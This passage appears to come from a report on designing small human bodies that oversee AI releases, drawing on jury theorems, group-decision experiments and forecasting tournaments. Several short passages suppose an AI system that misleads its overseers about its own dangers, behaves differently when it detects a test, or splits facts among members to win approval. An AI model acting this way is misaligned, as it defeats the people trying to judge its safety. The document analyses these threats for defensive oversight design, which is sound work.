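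| Members | π = 0 | π = 0.2 | π = 0.286 | π = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.560 | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.353 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.645 | 0.500 | 0.310 |
| 15 | 0.950 | 0.682 | 0.500 | 0.263 |

Without any influence, enlarging the body from five members to nine raises the majority's accuracy from 0.837 to 0.901. At π = 0.2, the same change raises accuracy only from 0.611 to 0.645, and at π = 0.4 it lowers accuracy from 0.353 to 0.310.

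The turning point comes where each member is reduced to a coin toss. Setting p(1 − π) equal to one half gives

π = 1 − 1/(2p),

which is 0.286 when p is 0.7. More able members can withstand more influence, but only up to a point. The turning point is 0.167 for members who are right 60% of the time and 0.444 for those who are right 90% of the time. It can never exceed 0.5, since even members who make no mistakes of their own will usually be outvoted if the AI wins over more than half of them.

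Well before the turning point, influence can cancel the accuracy gained by adding members. At π = 0.2, a body needs 19 members to match the accuracy of one member who ignores the AI. This suggests that a body should try to limit influence before it adds seats. Experiments with persuasive AI give some indication of how large π could be.

The result that extra members do harm assumes that each member falls for the argument independently. The argument might instead convince everyone or no one. If it has a 40% chance of convincing the whole body and otherwise convinces no one, five members are right 50.2% of the time and nine members 54.1%. The larger body does slightly better, but a body of any size can be right at most 60% of the time. Real members probably fall somewhere between these cases, because they hear the same argument but differ in what they know. The model also leaves out discussion,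 in which a member convinced by the AI could convince others.

### An AI that is usually right

Most advisers are right at least sometimes, and a body that ignored a good one would lose useful advice. If the AI argues for the correct option, a member votes correctly either by following it or by judging correctly alone. At π = 0.4, this raises a member's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.82. When the AI argues for the wrong option, accuracy falls to 0.42, as before. The next table keeps π at 0.4 and shows the majority's overall accuracy when the AI is right on 50%, 70% or 90% of questions.

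| Members | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.754 | 0.861 |
| 5 | 0.654 | 0.775 | 0.896 |
| 9 | 0.649 | 0.784 | 0.920 |
| 15 | 0.630 | 0.777 | 0.924 |
| 25 | 0.604 | 0.762 | 0.921 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.900 |

The best sizes across the columns are five, nine and 15 members, but the differences near each peak are too small to justify choosing one of these numbers. A very large body reproduces the AI's verdict because the followers always decide the vote. A smaller body sometimes departs from that verdict by chance, which is useful when the AI is often wrong.

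*Epistemic democracy with defensible premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2010) proves a jury theorem that is more favourable to large groups, concluding that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of result assumes that some questions mislead members into being wrong more often than right, but that members' accuracy is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below one half by the same margin. The AI in the table breaks this condition because it sometimes pushes accuracy down to 0.42, which is 0.08 below one half, while accuracy is never exactly 0.58. Larger bodies are therefore not guaranteed to do better.

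A good average record can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, five members decide correctly 89.6% of the time, compared with 83.7% if they ignore it. (The AI must be right about 80% of the time to help a body of five and 87% to help a body of nine, since nine members do better on their own.) But on the 10% of questions where the AI argues for the wrong option, the five are right only 35% of the time. If a system is honest about routine matters but misleading about its own dangers, an oversight body that trusts it could improve its overall record and still fail at its main task.

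### Karge's threshold for influence and ability

*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) extends the opinion-leader model to members of unequal ability and any finite number of options. Members use approval voting, in which each may vote for as many options as they like. Their ability is measured by Δp, the margin by which their average chance of privately approving the correct option exceeds their average chance of approving any wrong one. With two options and one vote each, members who are right 70% of the time have a Δp of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

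Suppose that there are n members and m options, and that the leader approves the correct option with probability p̂. The probability that the correct option wins is then at least

1 − (m − 1)[p̂·exp(−½nΔp²(1 − π)²) + (1 − p̂)·exp(−½n(Δp(1 − π) − π)²)].

The second exponential covers the case where the leader does not approve the correct option. In it, Δp(1 − π) is the lead that members' own judgement gives the correct option, and π is the most that the leader's followers can take away. The correct option stays ahead on average only if π is below Δp/(Δp + 1). For a Δp of 0.4, this limit is 0.286, the same turning point as in the simple calculation. The two calculations agree exactly for any two-option vote, because Δp is then 2p − 1, so Δp/(Δp + 1) = (2p − 1)/(2p) = 1 − 1/(2p).

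The bound is of little use for small bodies. For five members with a Δp of 0.4 and no influence, it guarantees a success rate of only 0.33, while the true rate is 0.837. With a leader who is always wrong and π = 0.2, the guarantee falls to 0.04, while the true rate is 0.611. Under that much influence, the bound requires 320 members to guarantee 90% accuracy, although about 110 would be enough. The bound is loose because it must hold for every mix of abilities with the same average, and because exponential bounds of this type are meant to show how quickly errors disappear as a group grows large. The exact calculation should be used for a body of five or nine.

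Karge then compares two ways to improve a group: raising Δp by an amount λ, or lowering π by an amount ε. In the worst case, where the leader never approves the correct option, only the second exponential remains, so the group with the larger lead does better. Raising ability adds λ(1 − π) to the lead, and lowering influence adds ε(Δp + 1). Lowering influence is therefore at least as good if

ε ≥ λ(1 − π)/(Δp + 1).

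Suppose that members are right 70% of the time and π is 0.2. Training that makes them right 75% of the time raises Δp from 0.4 to 0.5, so λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.057. Either this training or reducing π by 0.057, to 0.143, raises the accuracy of a five-member majority from 0.611 to 0.683. The threshold is exact for small bodies in this case, even though the bound it comes from is very loose.

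In this example, a one-point cut in influence (π) is worth about one point of accuracy. The threshold can make influence look more important than that, because a reduction of 0.057 in π seems to outweigh an improvement of 0.1 in Δp. But Δp rises by two points for every point of accuracy. The same cut is worth more as influence grows, and at π = 0.4 it is worth about 1.2 points of accuracy.

Karge states the threshold as a general result, but the derivation covers only a leader who never approves the correct option. If the leader is always right and there are two options, lowering the leader's influence makes the group worse. An appointments panel can use the threshold to prepare for a deceptive AI but shouldn't use it to judge an adviser whose reliability is unknown.

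Karge also defines a group as more diverse if its members are less likely to follow the leader. Five people with identical training and methods would count as diverse if they all ignored the AI. For an oversight body, diversity in this sense means only that members judge independently of the AI, so the result supports recruiting people who think differently only if doing so lowers π.

Karge shows that the bound depends only on the average of members' individual π values, so members need not be equally open to influence. In a small body, however, the distribution of influence makes some difference. If one member of five always follows the AI and the other four never do, the average π is 0.2 and the majority is right 65.2% of the time, compared with 61.1% when all five have a π of 0.2. This is a modest argument for letting only one voting member talk to the system, as long as that person does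 not repeat its arguments to the others. Concentrating influence no longer helps when two members always follow the AI. The other three must then all be right, which happens 34.3% of the time, compared with 35.3% when the same influence is spread evenly.

### Shared evidence and the value of another source

A body can also reach the wrong answer without a persuader if its members share misleading evidence. Dietrich and List point out that this possibility limits the body's accuracy, so it may be unable to meet a high standard of proof. Suppose a body must be at least 95% sure that a model is safe before releasing it. If safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, and all members relied on the same briefing, which is right 70% of the time, even a unanimous vote could not justify a release.

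Condorcet's arithmetic still works here if one counts independent sources instead of members. If each briefing is right 70% of the time, the ceiling on the body's accuracy rises from 70% with one briefing to 78.4% with three independent briefings and 83.7% with five.

A new test is not always a new source in the required sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who run separate tests for a virus on the same patient, whose physiology might make all the tests unreliable. An AI system that behaves differently when it detects a test could spoil several evaluations in the same way, even if unconnected teams run them.

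In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2024), Dietrich and Spiekermann separate two reasons why a group falls short. A group has an information gap when there is evidence that no member has, and adding members can close this gap. It has an efficiency gap when members have the evidence between them but their votes use it poorly, and discussion may close this gap. In their model, each member adds up the evidence they hold and votes accordingly. During discussion, members share some of their evidence, and others absorb some of what they hear.

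Voting can misuse evidence in three ways. Widely held evidence counts too much because it affects many votes. A member with strong evidence has no more votes than one with weak evidence. And two facts that mean little separately but a lot together are wasted if different members hold them. Discussion reliably reduces the second and third problems, but it can make the first worse.

Dietrich and Spiekermann identify four situations in which this can make the majority less accurate than it was before the discussion:

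- Members start with entirely separate evidence.
- Members are very bad at sharing evidence but very good at absorbing it.
- Some evidence is much easier to share than the rest.
- Some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

In the second situation, the few points that anyone expresses reach everybody and sway every vote. The fourth situation may be the most relevant to persuasive AI. A system's fluent explanation is easy to take in, but a tester may struggle to put unease about odd results into words, so discussion could spread the explanation through the body while the unease stays with the tester. Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend discussion that involves substantial sharing and favours no type of evidence, though it may favour some people over others. In an oversight body, this could mean giving the tester more time to speak than the member who summarises the AI's case.

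### Experts and diverse teams with different sources

The models so far treat influence and evidence as given. In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf (2025) examined how the choice of members affects which sources a small group uses. In the model, each source independently supports the correct option with its own fixed probability. Each person consults five sources and adopts the view most of them support.

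Sharing a few sources can help a team of three if those sources are much better than the rest, but hurt it if they are only slightly better. Suppose there are 18 sources, each person consults three, and the team decides by majority. If four sources are right 90% of the time and the others are no better than a coin toss, three experts who use the good sources are right 97% of the time, while three people who use only the others are right half the time. If the best four are instead right 60% of the time and the others 59%, three experts who share the best four are right 64.8% of the time, exactly as often as one of them alone. Three people who use nine different 59% sources are right 69.6% of the time.

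Duijf's main simulations used teams of nine people and either 13 or 17 sources. The average reliability of the sources ranged from 55% to 75%, with individual sources up to 10 points above or below the average. The expert team had the nine people with the highest individual accuracy. The diverse teams had people chosen to overlap as little as possible, and Duijf averaged the results of ten thousand such teams.

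The teams reached decisions in three ways. In the first, members stated their opinions and the majority won. In the second, they pooled all their evidence, counted each item once and chose the option that most of it supported. In the third, they pooled their evidence but counted an item again each time another member repeated it, which reflects people's tendency to believe what they hear often.

The method of deliberation affected which team won much less than Duijf expected. Under all three methods, expert teams won when the average source was right 55% or 60% of the time, and diverse teams won when it was right 70% or 75% of the time. The close cases were at 65%. With 17 sources of that average reliability, expert teams did better when members voted on their opinions, while diverse teams did better when members pooled their evidence and counted each item once.

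When the teams voted on opinions, the team of nine experts beat its best member by at most 1.7 percentage points, and two experts disagreed on no more than 25% of questions. In the third method, all nine experts repeated the evidence from each of the two best sources, and only one mentioned the ninth-best source. The expert team still won the opinion votes when its members were individually more accurate than the diverse team's members by more than about 8 percentage points. When the gap was smaller, the diverse team's independence made up for its members' lower accuracy.

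According to Duijf, diversity is favoured when problems are easy or the pool of people is already quite expert. A person whose five sources are each right 65% of the time is right about 76% of the time alone, so diversity starts to win somewhere around that level of individual accuracy. AI oversight may not meet these conditions, because the problems are hard and even specialists may fall below that level. This suggests that a body should first look for members with access to good evidence and only then try to reduce the overlap between them.

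The diverse teams lose mainly because they consult every source, including those whose accuracy is close to or below chance. When average reliability is 55%, the worst sources are right only 45% of the time. An AI system's statements about its own safety could be even less reliable if the system has a reason to mislead. Duijf recommends selecting for diversity with "epistemic guardrails" that keep weak evidence out. A body could do this by first checking its sources and then choosing members who draw on different sources among those that pass.

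Duijf compared only the two extremes, so the simulations don't test a team that combines a few top experts with a few people who use other good sources. The model also fixes each source's reliability in advance. A developer or an AI system that knew which sources the members trusted could try to corrupt those sources first, and the team of experts would be more exposed because it relies on so few.

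### Averaging estimates

When an oversight body estimates a risk instead of voting, it can average its members' numbers. Hong and Page have an exact formula for this too, the diversity prediction theorem. If members give estimates s₁ to sₙ with an average of c, and the true value is θ, then

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)².

The group's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their estimates, which Hong and Page call predictive diversity. Suppose three members estimate a 10%, 30% and 40% chance of a serious incident, and the true figure is 20%. Their squared errors are 100, 100 and 400, which average 200. Their average estimate is 26.7%, and the spread around it is 155.6. The group's squared error is therefore 200 − 155.6 = 44.4, which is lower than any single member's.

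The formula is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers, and the group's squared error can never exceed the members' average squared error. Ability and diversity each contribute one term, but Romaniega argues that the terms do not play symmetric roles, so the formula does not show that the two are equally valuable. Both terms depend on the same estimates, so changing one usually changes the other. If the third member had said 70% instead of 40%, diversity would have quadrupled to 622.2, but the average squared error would have risen to 900 and the group's error to 277.8, more than six times what it was. A large enough reduction in the members' average squared error guarantees a smaller group error, but no increase in diversity does.

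Romaniega is right about large changes, but small improvements in members' ability don't guarantee a more accurate group either. If someone who gives the right answer of 20% replaces the member who said 10%, the members' average squared error falls from 200 to 166.7. But the group's squared error rises from 44.4 to 100, because the low estimate had been offsetting the two high ones. An appointments panel therefore needs candidates' past estimates on the same questions to judge how their errors would combine.

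The identity also shows how shared influence can do damage that is hard to see in any one member. Suppose an AI system argues that the risk is 40%, and each of the original three members moves halfway towards that number. Their estimates become 25%, 35% and 40%. The average squared error rises only slightly, from 200 to 216.7, and the first member is closer to the truth than before. But the spread falls from 155.6 to 38.9, and the group's squared error quadruples to 177.8. Adding members would not solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the average of many independent estimates approaches the true value only if the estimates are correct on average, and an adviser who pulls everyone in the same direction violates that condition.

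## Laboratory experiments on small groups

Voting models take members' accuracy and mutual influence as given. Laboratory experiments can measure both, because the experimenter knows the right answer and controls what each member sees. The experiments also show what happens when members talk to each other, which most voting models leave out.

### From two members to eight

Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, gave 760 students a code in which ten letters stood for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn, the solvers proposed a sum in letters, saw the answer in letters, and guessed what a letter stood for. Students worked alone or in groups of two to five. The researchers compared each group with the best of an equal number of people working alone. This is a demanding test, since five people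 working alone have five chances to include someone exceptional.

In one experiment with puzzles, groups of three or more beat the best individuals. Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately, and that groups of three, four and five did equally well. The researchers concluded that groups of three therefore use people more efficiently (quoted in The Psychologist). *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found the same improvement from two members to three on similar puzzles.

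A code puzzle probably suits very small groups because anyone who finds the answer can prove it to the rest. *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) used a task with no such proof, in which 252 Berkeley undergraduates ran the central bank of a simulated economy. At a random point a lasting shock hit the economy, and the students had to detect it among smaller fluctuations and adjust the interest rate. Students lost points for missing their inflation and unemployment targets, and for every rate change. Each student played 12 games alone, 12 in a group of four or eight, and then 12 more alone.

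Groups averaged 86.6 points out of 100 and individuals 81.1. Practice may explain part of this gap. Individuals averaged about 77 points in their first 12 games, so they must have averaged about 85 in their last 12, less than two points below the groups.

Groups of eight scored 2.3 points more than groups of four. The difference fell to 1.3 points once Blinder and Morgan controlled for members' average skill, and to 1.0 once they also controlled for the best member's skill. None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. The spread of skill within a group also made no difference, although this was not a test of cognitive diversity.

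In half of the sessions, the student with the highest individual score led the group, broke ties and earned double. These groups did no better than groups without a leader. The result gives no support to choosing a chair for technical skill alone, but it doesn't show that a chair is useless, because the leaders had few real powers.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, also recommend small crowds of three to six well-chosen experts. Blinder and Morgan, however, gave all their students the same job, and they expect the returns from adding members to diminish more slowly when members specialise.

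### Facts that only one member knows

Specialists help a group only if they pass on what they know. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile, a task in which the best choice becomes clear only when members combine facts that each holds alone. Suppose three members must decide whether to release a model. There are four reasons to release it and six reasons to delay, all of equal weight. Everyone knows the reasons for release, but each member knows only two of the reasons for delay, which the other members don't know.

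| | Known reasons to release | Known reasons to delay | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 4 | 2 | Release |
| Member 2 | 4 (the same) | 2 (different) | Release |
| Member 3 | 4 (the same) | 2 (different) | Release |
| All members together | 4 | 6 | Delay |

Talking may not be enough to change their minds. If each member mentions any fact they know with a probability of 0.4, a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A fact that only one member knows comes up 40% of the time. On average, each member hears 1.6 of the four reasons for delay that they lacked, which brings their total to 3.6, still fewer than the four reasons for release. Members would have to mention more than half of what they know before the average member knew more reasons for delay than for release.

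Adding people who know only the shared facts shifts the discussion further toward those facts. With three such people added, each shared fact comes up 95% of the time, while the other facts still come up 40% of the time.

In *Pooling of unshared information in group decision making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose among three fictional candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, more than four in five groups chose the best candidate. When the facts were divided so that no member's share showed which candidate was best, an arrangement called a hidden profile, fewer than a quarter did.

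Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Hidden-profile groups did better when they brought up more of the facts that only one member knew. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, a hidden-profile experiment, reports that the meta-analysis also found that groups tend to stick with the option most members preferred before the discussion.

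These results suggest that members should circulate their evidence before anyone states a preference. They also point to a weakness in relying on a common briefing, because whoever writes it decides which facts all members share, and those facts will dominate the discussion.

### Allies and real dissenters

A member may also stay quiet to avoid standing alone. In *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), Solomon Asch described experiments in which students compared the lengths of lines and gave their answers aloud. All but one student in each group secretly worked for Asch, and they sometimes agreed on an obviously wrong answer. People judging alone almost never made such mistakes, but students facing a unanimous majority went along with its wrong answer about 37% of the time.

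A single opponent had almost no effect on a student's answers. Students erred 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% of the time against three, while larger majorities added little. If one other person gave the right answer, the student made only about a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell sharply when the other dissenter's answer was even more wrong than the majority's.

Asch's experiments suggest that a lone doubter on a body of four faces nearly as much pressure to conform as one on a body of nine. This is a reason to appoint outside members in pairs, so that each has a potential ally. But Asch's subjects were students judging lines among strangers, and an expert defending a considered opinion may be harder to move.

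Some organisations try to guarantee dissent by assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of this role with a person who really disagreed. The real dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates. Groups with a devil's advocate still sometimes make better choices than groups that simply talk, but the role can also increase personal friction.

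Dissenters can help even when they are wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose the best candidate more often, even if nobody had preferred that person at the start, and more often still if one member had.

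The benefits are less clear in workplaces. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2025) cites earlier meta-analyses that put the correlation between team performance and disagreement about the task at −0.23 and later at −0.01. Teams that perform badly may argue more as a result, so these correlations don't show that disagreement does harm. But they suggest that an oversight body should not treat frequent argument as evidence that it is working well.

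### Seeing other members' estimates

Members can influence each other without any discussion. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students gave five successive estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders the police had recorded in Switzerland in 2006. Between rounds, they saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money for accuracy but not for agreeing with each other.

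When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They placed 1,360 people in networks of 40 or in a control group without contact. In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, estimates became more alike and the group average became more accurate. People whose first estimates were accurate tended to revise them less, so they pulled the average towards the truth. In centralised networks, where everyone saw the estimate of one central person, the group's average was more likely to get worse.

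Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile such findings in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* by reanalysing four experiments with 2,885 people, including both of these. They found that the effect of social influence depends on how people's first estimates are distributed. Equal influence works better when the estimates are spread fairly evenly around their average. If most are low and a few are extremely high, giving some people more influence can help, because it reduces the effect of the extreme estimates.

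Suppose five members estimate that a system will cause 2, 3, 4, 5 and 86 serious incidents a year, and the true number is 5. Their average is 20. In Almaatouq and colleagues' model, one randomly chosen person gets extra weight ω, so the group's answer becomes

ω × (that person's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the average).

With ω at one third, the group's answer falls to between 14 and 15 if the influential person is one of the four low estimators, but rises to 42 if it is the fifth. The group gets closer to the truth in four cases out of five, but its average error is still 15 because the error in the remaining case is so large.

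A body can avoid this gamble by using the median or the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. The median of the five estimates is 4, and the geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, is 6.3. Lorenz and colleagues saw the same problem in real data when students estimated a number of murders. The true number was 198, while the students' first estimates had an ordinary average of 838, a geometric mean of 174 and a median of 170. The choice of method matters most for rare dangers, where members' estimates can easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

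The experiments had conflicting results on whether members should see each other's estimates before revising their own, but none provided evidence against recording separate estimates first. A body that does this can still use the original estimates if the discussion goes badly.

### Several small groups in parallel

Another way to combine discussion with independence is to let several groups deliberate separately and average their answers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues tried this with an audience of 5,180 people in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017). Working alone, everyone first answered general-knowledge questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Some then formed groups of five, discussed several questions for about a minute each, and agreed on an answer to each one.

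Navajas and colleagues report that averaging all the individual answers cut the error by 52% compared with the individual estimates. The average of the 280 groups' agreed answers was about 49% more accurate than the average of the whole crowd. Averaging the answers of just four groups, 20 people in total, was more accurate than averaging those of thousands of individuals.

Participants most often said they had "shared arguments and reasoned together", according to Delaware Public Media. The title of a 2025 follow-up by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, discussed in Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, attributes the benefit to "collective problem decomposition". For example, a group might estimate a tower's height from the number of storeys and the height of each.

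Discussion was much less useful in a recent experiment closer to AI oversight. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people read a debate between two AI systems on an unfamiliar scientific topic and decided which side was right. Some then discussed the question in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator. These participants were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

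Carro and colleagues report larger gains from voting, but they compare each group's votes before and after reading a debate, so most of the gain comes from reading the debate. After the debate, the majority was right 62.5% of the time, only slightly better than the 61.3% for individuals in the pooled data. Weighting votes by members' confidence raised the groups' accuracy to 65.3%.

The two experiments may have had different results because members of one had more to tell each other. People guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower draw on different knowledge, whereas Carro and colleagues' judges knew little about the topic beyond the debate they had all read. Similarly, *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that groups of three copies of one AI model did no better by deliberating than by averaging their separate estimates.

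A small, secretive body also cannot easily use parallel groups. Four groups of five need 20 people, and a body of five is too small to split usefully. A government or company could still ask two or three existing panels to judge the same release separately, provided the panels have different sources as well as different members.

### General group ability and team diversity

Some researchers believe that groups, like people, have a general ability that carries over from one task to another. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people in groups of two to five a range of tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores. This factor correlated only weakly with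 members' average intelligence (0.15). Groups scored higher on it if their members were good at reading emotions from people's eyes and shared speaking turns more equally.

In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2017) reported very different results from three studies with 312 people. Members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and equal turn-taking did not predict performance. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), a team that included Woolley, then pooled 22 studies with 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and reported that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

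The dispute leaves too much uncertainty for an appointments panel to rely on a test of collective intelligence. Accepting less able members because of the original correlation of 0.15 would be especially risky, since Bates and Gupta found individual ability to be so important.

There is much more research on team diversity. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, most of them about real teams rather than laboratory groups. The last column of the table shows the estimated range containing 80% of the true correlations across settings.

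| Kind of diversity | Average correlation with performance | Range across settings |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 |

All three averages are positive but tiny. With a correlation of 0.02, cognitive diversity accounts for 0.04% of the variation in performance. Cognitive and job-related diversity were more positively linked to performance on complex tasks, which is encouraging for oversight bodies, but these differences were also small.

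About 60% of the measures behind the figure for cognitive diversity concerned members' level of education or the subject of their degree, so the figure is weak evidence about differences in how people approach a problem. Two computer scientists, one with a doctorate and one without, would count as diverse in education even if they tested a model in the same way. Job-related diversity, which includes differences in professional function, may be closer to what an oversight body needs.

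These results are also correlations from teams that were not randomly assembled, and 43% of the data came from top management teams. The meta-analysis is strong evidence against expecting large gains from the kinds of diversity that show on a CV, but weaker evidence about whether it helps to add a member who brings a separate source of information or a different way to test a model.

Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that members of more demographically diverse teams tended to sort each other into "us" and "them" more, which is called social categorisation. An oversight body whose members have very different backgrounds may therefore need more help sharing information, even if it has more information to share.

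### Strangers with little at stake

Most of the laboratory groups were strangers who worked together for no more than an hour or two. Blinder and Morgan's students earned about $20 for a 90-minute session. Members of an oversight body may meet for years, which gives them time to learn whose judgement to trust on which questions, but also more reason to avoid offending each other. Their decisions also have higher stakes, which could make them search harder for problems or make them more afraid to be the one who holds up a launch.

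The tasks also had known answers, which release decisions rarely have. Apart from Asch's accomplices, hardly anyone in these experiments was trying to lead the group to a wrong answer. Stasser and Titus divided facts among students to see whether they would pool them, but a developer or an AI system seeking approval could divide facts among the members of an oversight body to prevent them from doing so.

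## Forecasting tournaments

Laboratory groups mostly work on artificial problems for an hour or two. In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability of real events over months or years, and the organisers score every estimate once they know the outcome. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes these contests as level playing fields that reveal which people, teams or algorithms make more accurate estimates. Luck matters less over hundreds of questions. The organisers can't steer anyone towards the right answer, because they don't know it either, and they can randomly assign people to work alone or in teams. These features make tournaments the best available evidence on how an oversight body should estimate risks.

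### Scoring a forecast

Many tournaments use the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Suppose a member of an oversight body gives an 80% chance that a developer will report a serious incident this year, and so a 20% chance that it won't. If the developer reports one, the member's score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.28. The best score is 0 and the worst is 2. Answering 50% to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5.

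Forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.42 by saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.50 by saying 90%.

A good score requires both calibration and resolution. Calibration means that events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Resolution means giving clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. If one model release in ten leads to an incident, a forecaster who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and can't tell an oversight body which release to delay. That forecaster would still average 0.18, so scores are comparable only between people who answer similar questions.

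### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, a US intelligence research agency began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts two years in a row. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiments that the project ran on its own forecasters. The 199 questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

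In the first year, 1,593 people gave probabilities for the events. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25 people. They also randomly assigned each person to one of two 45-minute training courses or no training. The more effective course taught probability, including how to start from the frequency of similar past events and avoid overconfidence.

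In the second year, the project kept the conditions that had worked best and limited teams to 15 members. It also put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, whom it called superforecasters, into five elite teams of 12. The table shows individual forecasters' average second-year Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
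|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the error of people who worked alone by 0.03, and working in a team lowered the error of untrained people by 0.07. Most of the benefit of teams seems to have come from exchanging articles and reasons. In the first year, untrained people who saw only the spread of others' forecasts had an error of 0.39 in the middle weeks, compared with 0.40 for those who worked alone and 0.33 for those in teams. The teams had also been trained to work together, which may explain part of their advantage.

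Mellers and colleagues conclude that their results "strongly disconfirm the expectations of pro-independence theorists". This goes too far, because they compared the average scores of individuals. Independence is supposed to improve a group's combined forecast, whose squared error equals the members' average error minus the spread of their estimates. Suppose the spread is 0.10 among people who work alone and 0.02 among teammates who have talked. Subtracting these from the average errors of 0.39 and 0.32 would give combined errors of 0.29 and 0.30, so the teams would no longer have an advantage. The experiment shows that teamwork makes members better forecasters, but not that a team's combined forecast beats that of the same number of people working apart.

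Teams can also share a mistake. In one tournament question, forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, which was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people who worked alone.

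### What selection by track record added

The top forecasters of the first year stayed ahead in the second, whereas they would have fallen back towards the average if they had simply been lucky. In the middle weeks of the second year they scored 0.19, a third lower than ordinary trained teams (lower scores are better). *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that top performers avoided this decline two years in a row and describes putting them in elite teams as the winning strategy.

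Selection may not explain the whole gap. The project had no comparison group of top forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams or worked alone, so its results don't separate their skill from the effect of working with each other. The top forecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. An oversight body that recruits excellent forecasters but gives them only an afternoon to read a briefing should expect a smaller benefit.

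Other tournament results also favour selection. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), small elite crowds were more accurate than larger, less select ones, both when people stated probabilities and when they traded in a prediction market. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) followed 743 forecasters and found that their skill was surprisingly consistent over time. Cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness all predicted accuracy.

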